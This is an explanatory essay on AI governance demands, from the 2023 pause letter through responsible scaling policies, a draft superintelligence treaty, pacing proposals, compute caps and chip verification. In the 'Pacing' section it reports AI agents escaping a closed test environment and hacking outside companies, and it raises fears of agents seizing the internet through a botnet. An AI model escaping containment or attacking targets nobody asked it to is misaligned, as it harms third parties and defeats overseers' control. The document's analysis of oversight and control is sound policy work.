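An extreme demand might help a movement by making a moderate demand look reasonable, which scholars of protest call a positive radical flank effect. It could also discredit everyone in the movement. Historical cases rarely show which effect occurred, because radical groups may appear as a result of a moderate group's success or failure rather than causing it.

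*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this effect with 2,772 people. In the second, about 1,650 participants read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Some also read that its members organised peaceful marches and classes, and others that they damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Each participant saw one of the four combinations of goal and tactics.

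Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations. These are the average scores for support for that moderate group:

| First group's demand | Peaceful tactics | Violent or destructive tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End to all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 3.8 points on average (about a seventh of a standard deviation), a small but statistically clear effect. The radical demand made no clear difference. Participants who read about the stone-throwers saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The radical group's tactics and demand both reduced support for the radical group itself.

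The first experiment, on animal rights, gave a similar result. A demand to end all human use of animals made people identify somewhat more with a moderate group but did not clearly increase their support for it. Radical tactics did not reduce support for the movement's wider aims in either experiment.

The finding about demands is less secure than the one about tactics. In the climate experiment, participants' ratings of how radical the tactics were differed by 46 points between the two versions, but their ratings of the two demands differed by only 26, so a more shocking demand might have had more effect. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged comparison. In real life, opponents try to link moderates with radicals, and moderates may have to work to distinguish themselves. *They're going too far*, an experiment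 with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radical ones.

Public sympathy is also only part of what decides a treaty. Unlike governments, the participants had no weapons to give up and no enemy to worry about. There is some evidence that the threat of a ban can make reluctant governments offer rules. The CCW's members agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions only after Norway had launched talks on a ban outside the convention. The major powers that had resisted a mandate now faced a treaty that others would write without them. Dozens of states backed Norway's demand and no opponent could block the new forum, so the demand put more pressure on those powers than it had inside the CCW.

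## Frontier AI, from a pause to conditional scaling and pacing

People who think frontier AI is dangerous have made different demands since 2023. Some wanted a six-month pause in training the most capable models. Others wanted companies to continue unless their safeguards fell behind. In 2025 campaigners called for a prohibition on AI far more capable than people, and in 2026 company employees and executives began asking for a slower pace. The call for prohibition came two and a half years after the call for a pause, so the demands did not simply soften over time.

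### Six months

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, researchers and public figures asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

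The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Other AI work could continue. The signatories also made a long list of regulatory demands, including new agencies, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm.

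The letter was vaguer about how the pause would end. The new rules were supposed to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody was assigned to decide whether they did, and the letter did not say what would happen if six months passed without an answer. It also did not explain how anyone would verify that a company had stopped. A footnote cited human germline modification as something society had already paused, although scientists have never agreed on how that halt should end.

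The companies did not pause. A year later, the institute's Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre welcomed new government measures, such as the European Union's AI Act, and pressed for audited safety rules, stronger regulators and legal liability. All three demands had been in the 2023 letter, but Aguirre's list left out the letter's call for a six-month halt.

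### Conditional scaling

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the first responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company keeps building more capable models only while it meets safety conditions it has set for itself. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

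Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. It tied capability thresholds to required safeguards, and Anthropic would have to stop if it could not put those safeguards in place. For example, if tests showed that a new model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It would also need enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

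The first version of the commitment let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

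Anthropic introduced its weapons safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that they had. The safeguards proved practical, so the company never had to decide whether to keep its promise to halt.

### The case for waiting

Karnofsky, who promoted these policies, would have preferred a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at more than 10 percent if companies developed powerful AI soon. Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". This ideal pause would be global and backed by regulation, and would cover better algorithms and new hardware as well as larger models.

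Karnofsky feared that campaigners would get a partial pause instead. Researchers might move to countries without one. A government might ban large training runs while companies kept improving their algorithms and stockpiling chips, and progress would then jump when the ban ended. He thought an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good even if other countries didn't join, but that one based on an executive order the next president might cancel would be bad.

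Conditional policies could attract people who would never support an immediate pause. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can still agree that a company should stop if its model turns out to help terrorists. Karnofsky hoped this agreement would lead to stricter regulation than companies would impose on themselves.

Other supporters of a conditional pause added that waiting would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and that governments might accept a longer halt than they would in 2023 as evidence of danger grew. Companies would find it easier to promise a later pause because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing. These supporters conceded that a conditional rule is harder to explain to the public and easier for a company to manipulate, and that it might take effect too late. They proposed setting the thresholds low to leave a margin for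 error.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had signed the March letter, thought the policies were doing harm. In an essay that autumn, he and Gabe wrote that people who privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop were lying when they publicly praised scaling policies. They argued that this praise led politicians and investors to conclude that there was an acceptable way to continue and that only a fringe wanted a stop.

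That accusation does not fit Karnofsky, who had openly stated his preference for a pause. One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. The complaint about the effect is harder to dismiss, because a compromise can make the original demand look unreasonable even if everyone who supports the compromise is sincere. Leahy and Gabe reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the policy to present a moratorium as the extreme position, and that another group promoting such policies had called them a "pragmatic middle ground". But the evidence for this effect comes from Leahy and Gabe's own conversations, and no company had agreed to pause in the six months before the policies existed.

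### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The main changes, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and by Williams and Freund, were these:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | No general commitment to halt |
| Role of competitors | Start with strong safeguards; may lower them if others lack them | Start with weaker ones; strengthen them if others do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
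| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Model can replace an entry-level remote researcher | Model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Explain how Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue published safety goals; a "strong argument" for safety is only an industry recommendation |
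| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised to delay development in two situations, both involving models at the new research threshold. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its significant lead. If all its competitors at that threshold can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor can't make that argument. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April revision stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

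In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that governments had acted slowly and that it could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

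The trouble with the tests weakens an important part of the 2023 argument for waiting. Supporters had expected evidence of danger to become clearer as models improved, and a conditional halt works only if someone can tell when the condition is met. Anthropic cautiously responded to its doubt by adding safeguards, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

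Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report on high risks probably will not, and companies that copied the first policy may now weaken their own. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

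### The return of prohibition

The Future of Life Institute had already made a more far-reaching demand in October 2025, when it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the total later passed 134,000.

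Supporters disagreed about what they had signed. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a written comment quoted by The Daily Beast, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Because the proposal has conditions for ending, it is closest to a moratorium, though it could last indefinitely. Like the 2015 summit statement on gene editing, it has the weakness of making permission depend on a broad consensus without saying who would judge whether it existed.

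The 2025 demand is stricter than the 2023 letter because it has no six-month limit, but looser because it applies to a technology that did not yet exist, whereas the letter would have stopped work that companies were about to do. A company could accept the prohibition and keep building larger models for years, as long as it believed none of them would be superintelligent.

### What a global halt would require

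A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that addressed this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

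Coalition members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, and the draft includes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

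The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval. A major invention could make this happen sooner. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing would not last without such restrictions.

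Verification would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few factories can make. Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and challenge inspections to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips to confirm that owners were running existing models, not training new ones.

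Research is harder to monitor. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project.

The halt might last for decades. Governments could consider lifting it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also need strong controls on misuse and a carefully monitored global project to develop the technology. The 2023 letter said much less about how a pause would end, but even with these conditions, governments would still have to judge whether researchers had solved enough.

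Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the powers it creates. They also concede that the plan lacks political will, and propose reaching it in stages. They warn against delay because hidden facilities and better algorithms would make a later agreement harder to verify. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

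### Pacing

In 2026, AI companies began warning that their models were speeding up the development of the next ones. On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code and became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

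A week later, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) put the figure at 1,324 a few days later and named senior signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An early count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Zvi, 2026) suggests that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

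The employees asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, had stressed this distinction for some time. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want governments to prepare for one.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

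The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, which would have left researchers little to study. He thought researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

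In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believed that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits, and that companies could build it safely. The essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases.

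The most specific proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait that long before using it to improve future ones, though it could keep using older models for that work. The rule is meant to prevent a cycle in which each AI system builds the next without people understanding the result. Amodei also committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version.

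### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period but thought they would not slow AI nearly enough. The group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models, however small. Its median results were:

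| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer.

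These are one group's estimates of unprecedented events, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible results is wide. But they allow a rough comparison with Amodei's aim. If safety research needs an extra year or two, the waiting period would provide less than half a year of it, unless regulators lengthened the wait or added other limits.

Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. A determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown would follow. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Lifland also prefers a compute cap on AI research to a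 rule that blocks models once they reach certain capabilities.

Pausing first has an obvious risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Negotiators would have to move quickly, and China might gain by drawing the talks out. Amodei's plan avoids that risk but depends on companies making AI safe in the much shorter time a modest slowdown provides. The two sides disagree at least as much about how hard alignment is as about China.

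### Who should set the pace

Some critics don't think companies should design the limits at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that each proposal would benefit the company. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm from their products. Someone could hold all of these views without wanting a pause.

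Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fraction of that would soon be applying to join the company they were checking. Amodei's November essay partly answers the first point by proposing to make the access a legal requirement. It is less clear how a law would keep evaluators from wanting the better-paid jobs.

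Others reject both a pause and pacing because they do not accept that the danger is real. A reader who replied to Karnofsky in 2023 compared the warnings to predicting an asteroid strike without having seen an asteroid. That comparison is less apt after the OpenAI incident, in which agents attacked real companies. However, nobody was hurt, and someone can consider the incident a serious security failure and still doubt that AI threatens human survival.

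### Who changed their demands

Most of the movement from a pause to pacing came from different people making different demands:

| Date | Who | Demand | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause training beyond GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Halt its own work if safeguards are not ready | When they are ready |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
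| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Halt large training runs and related research worldwide | Proven alignment methods and strong controls |
| July 2026 | Company employees | Build the tools for pacing | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Waiting periods, testing and power to block models | Each wait after 60 to 90 days or longer |
| December 2026 | Lifland | Pause, then negotiate a slowdown | Depends on the talks with China |

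The Future of Life Institute went from asking for a short pause to asking for an open-ended prohibition. People at MIRI hardly changed their position. Leahy and Gabe named two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the clearest voices for a complete stop in 2023, and the 2025 draft treaty turned that demand into detailed rules.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt alone, but by November its chief executive wanted a law that could force every American developer to wait. Both positions follow from the belief that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. Karnofsky's position changed more clearly, from wanting company policies to include conditional pauses in 2023 to leading the rewrite that removed Anthropic's conditional pause less than three years later.

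Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also welcomed the milder proposal in Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. But the organisations that campaigned for a halt have not adopted pacing as a substitute. Support for pacing has come mainly from inside the companies, where most people had never asked for a pause.

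## What the weapons record implies for frontier AI

Two current demands about frontier AI are specific enough to test against the history of weapons bans. The first is an international halt enforced by a compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed version. The second would let companies keep building more capable models as long as outside reviewers accept a safety case for each one. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Amodei's proposed law comes close to this second demand.

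The factors that best predicted whether governments accepted a limit favour safety cases. Those that helped a limit last mostly favour a compute cap. These ratings assume that safety cases would begin as the law of one country:

| Factor | Favours | How strongly | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the holder | Safety cases | Strongly | Companies and governments keep the technology |
| Substitutes | Safety cases | Weakly | Existing models replace only some of what stronger ones would do |
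| Number of actors | Safety cases | Moderately | One country can start alone |
| Forum | Safety cases | Strongly | A legislature can act by majority vote |
| Reciprocity | Safety cases | Weakly | The law does not depend on a rival's promise |
| Clear line | Compute cap | Strongly | A number leaves less to judgement |
| Verification | Compute cap | Moderately | Inspectors can count chips |

### Why a halt is harder to agree

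The largest obstacle to a halt is how valuable frontier AI is. In the earlier comparison, the main holders of a weapon or civilian technology never accepted a ban on it if it was highly valuable and had no good substitute. A halt would require the United States and China to give up the next generation of models, whereas a safety-case law would only delay a model until its developer could justify the claim that it was safe.

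But that value depends on what governments believe. A government that feared extinction as Scher and colleagues do would see no advantage in having superintelligence first, though they acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was that worried in mid-2025. High value would also put pressure on reviewers to accept safety cases once a law was in force, because rejecting one would hold up an extremely profitable product.

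The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, which are a partial substitute for stronger ones, so a halt would take away less than a submarine ban would have taken from France in 1922. But an older model would do little to reassure a company or army that suspects its rival of building a better one.

The draft starts with only two countries, and the American and Soviet missile treaties show that two rivals can agree on complicated limits. But Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so nearly every country would eventually have to take part. A two-country pact on AI could then run into trouble over a third power, as New START did over China.

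The choice of forum also favours safety cases. Congress could pass a law by majority vote, and according to Amodei a White House accord has already recommended outside evaluators across the industry. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Only those two countries could block a decision, whereas any of the CCW's 128 members can block one there, but they are also the countries with the most to give up. An international agreement on safety cases would face the same difficulty.

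A government that discovered a secret training run could restart its own, much as armies could retaliate for a gas attack with gas of their own. That threat would do little to deter anyone who expected cheating to give them a decisive lead.

Some researchers think one side could slow down without waiting for the others. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops research on more capable models, moves its staff to safety and products, and resumes if others do not follow. It argues that this could be easier than a joint pause, in which each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If so, restraint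 would put one side at less of a disadvantage than it did with most weapons, although it would not stop China's own research.

### Compute caps against capability thresholds

Every party can understand a limit of 10²⁴ training operations, while "safe enough" is much vaguer but closer to what people care about. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published the second essay on pacing, the AI Futures Project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). In it, Westover argues against relying on safety cases, a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must stop development if it cannot.

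Westover compares planning to stop later to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Similarly, even if auditors could always tell whether releasing a model would do direct harm, the company could still invent methods that spies would steal and use to build a dangerous model elsewhere. A promise to stop later also does little to convince rivals, whereas a company that stops now visibly gives something up.

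No such box exists. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Auditors might also treat some companies more leniently than others, or delay a safe model for too long.

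Westover would begin by limiting the inputs to AI research. A law could forbid companies to use any model less than six months old for that research, or cap the computing power they use for it, perhaps at 10 percent of their total at the end of 2026 or even at zero. Companies would use the time gained to improve their security and develop a science of risk assessment, while governments tried to negotiate an international ban.

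In Amodei's view, the danger depends on how a company builds and guards its models. Safeguards affect whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the company trains it and how well researchers can see what is happening inside it. Two models of the same size may therefore carry very different risks, but a compute cap would treat them alike. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company would then have a commercial reason to improve its safeguards, because it could not continue without them.

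OpenAI's leaders hold a similar view. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that, to progress past each threshold, companies should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place".

Part of Westover's criticism does not apply to Amodei's plan. Amodei wants companies to assess risks when they begin training a model and when they start using it internally, so reviewers would not have to wait for its release. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to test whether thieves could steal the model's weights. Thieves could still steal research ideas, which are harder to protect. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have the power to block a model. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are probably unavoidable, but prefers them to trusting the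 companies.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Anthropic has found its own thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The closest successful precedent for safety cases is probably the 1976 NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, but in that case scientists could test the risk from altered bacteria on mice. No comparable experiment can show that a model more capable than any before it will stay under control.

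A compute cap has the opposite weakness, because the line is clear but may be in the wrong place. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it to pick out models for closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards they need. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap of 10²⁶ would have missed them. The cap in the draft treaty is a hundred times lower, so it is less likely to miss such models but forbids far more.

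OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) agrees that companies could game such a limit, but argues that it would be harder to game than a safety case because it is a concrete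 number.

A cap works better between governments that distrust each other. China has little reason to accept an American auditor's opinion that an American model is safe, but it could check a number. A standard that needs judgement is more workable within one country, where a regulator can question a company, demand more tests and change its mind. Westover's plan also needs judgement, because someone would have to decide when scientists knew how to build powerful AI safely. The main difference is that the ban would stay in place while experts debated this, so companies would have to wait.

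### Counting chips

A government cannot see how many operations a foreign company has used, so the draft treaty limits the chips. The largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, 16 Nvidia H100s, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which gives the following times for a secret training run:

| Size of run | Status under the draft | Time at full speed | Time at half speed |
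|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Needs approval above this | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 10²³ operations | Needs approval | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden above this | 2 years | 4 years |

The chip limit therefore protects the upper line much better than the lower one. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could cross the lower line, above which approval is required, within two weeks. This might not matter much with today's methods, but if algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, in about two years a run of 10²³ operations could match one of nearly 10²⁴ today. Someone could also try to link many small clusters, so the draft limits their memory and the speed of the connections between them.

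Chips are a good place to start because they have few suppliers. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, but it describes this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage. But finding a chip does not reveal what it is computing, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage.

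Caps on research spending require even more detailed accounts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for research on new capabilities, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such reports. Without them, a company could, for example, obey a waiting period on its monitored chips while using unmonitored chips to do research with a new model.

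*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the full proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

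Reviewers of a safety case would need to see the model, the tests and the company's internal practices. Evaluators working inside the company can do this without a treaty, but they cannot examine a model they do not know exists, so a safety-case law would benefit from an account of the company's chips. The cap is only moderately easier to verify, because most methods for checking it under pressure are still unproven.

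### The treaties that advocates cite

Scher and colleagues write that a precedent from an earlier treaty shows that governments can put a measure into practice, but not that the measure will work. The precedents they cite are also weaker than the mechanisms they propose.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. The comparison holds in that states acted before armies depended on the weapon. But they acknowledge that the protocol would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, and say a treaty on superintelligence has to be stronger. Governments also had dazzlers as a substitute for blinding lasers and could describe the injury they were banning. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability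 nobody could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so in practice the computing limit serves as the definition.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match. It offers peaceful technology in return for inspections, and the draft would reserve supervised AI facilities for countries that join. In both cases the dangerous work requires scarce materials or equipment that governments can track. But the nuclear treaty placed its main burden on countries without the bomb, whereas the draft would require the United States and China to stop advancing, even though it would give them special powers. That is closer to the ambition of the Baruch Plan, except that the two countries would stop together, which avoids the dispute over who had to disarm first.

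The two treaties also have to meet very different standards of success. Nine nuclear-armed states is a good result compared with the 25 that people feared in the 1960s. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so by their standard a treaty with four failures would be worthless.

The proposed system for monitoring chips resembles the inspection of chemical plants. The draft's governing body has an Executive Council, a Director-General and challenge inspections, as the OPCW does. Chip owners could keep running existing models under inspection, much as chemical companies keep making listed products. Large data centres may be easier to find than a small chemical plant because they use so much electricity.

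The comparison fails in several places. Nerve agent is gone once inspectors have watched a government destroy it, but copies of a model's weights can still be used after inspectors have shut down the original. Inspectors took more than a decade to find Syria's hidden bombs, and an agreement on superintelligence might not survive such a delay. The draft also makes challenge inspections harder to start. An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, whereas the draft's council must approve each inspection, apparently by consensus. If so, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence.

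Peacetime limits between a few rivals are better precedents for a compute cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which both sides gave up a possible future advantage. Both treaties restrained the powers for years, and each ended after one power decided that the treaty no longer served its interests.

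People can also misuse the weapons record to argue against safety cases. Rules on how to use a weapon have worked poorly, but soldiers had to follow them in battle, where no regulator could stop violations. An AI company works in peacetime under a government that can inspect and fine it. Asbestos is a more relevant warning because manufacturers could not control it once it left the factory. Similarly, an AI company can monitor a model on its own servers but not a stolen copy.

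### Three ways in which AI is unlike a weapon

Frontier AI is general-purpose. A government that gives up poison gas can keep its chemical industry, but a single AI model may help one person find a new drug and another break into a hospital's computers. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A halt might delay those cures, and no weapons ban has had a comparable drawback.

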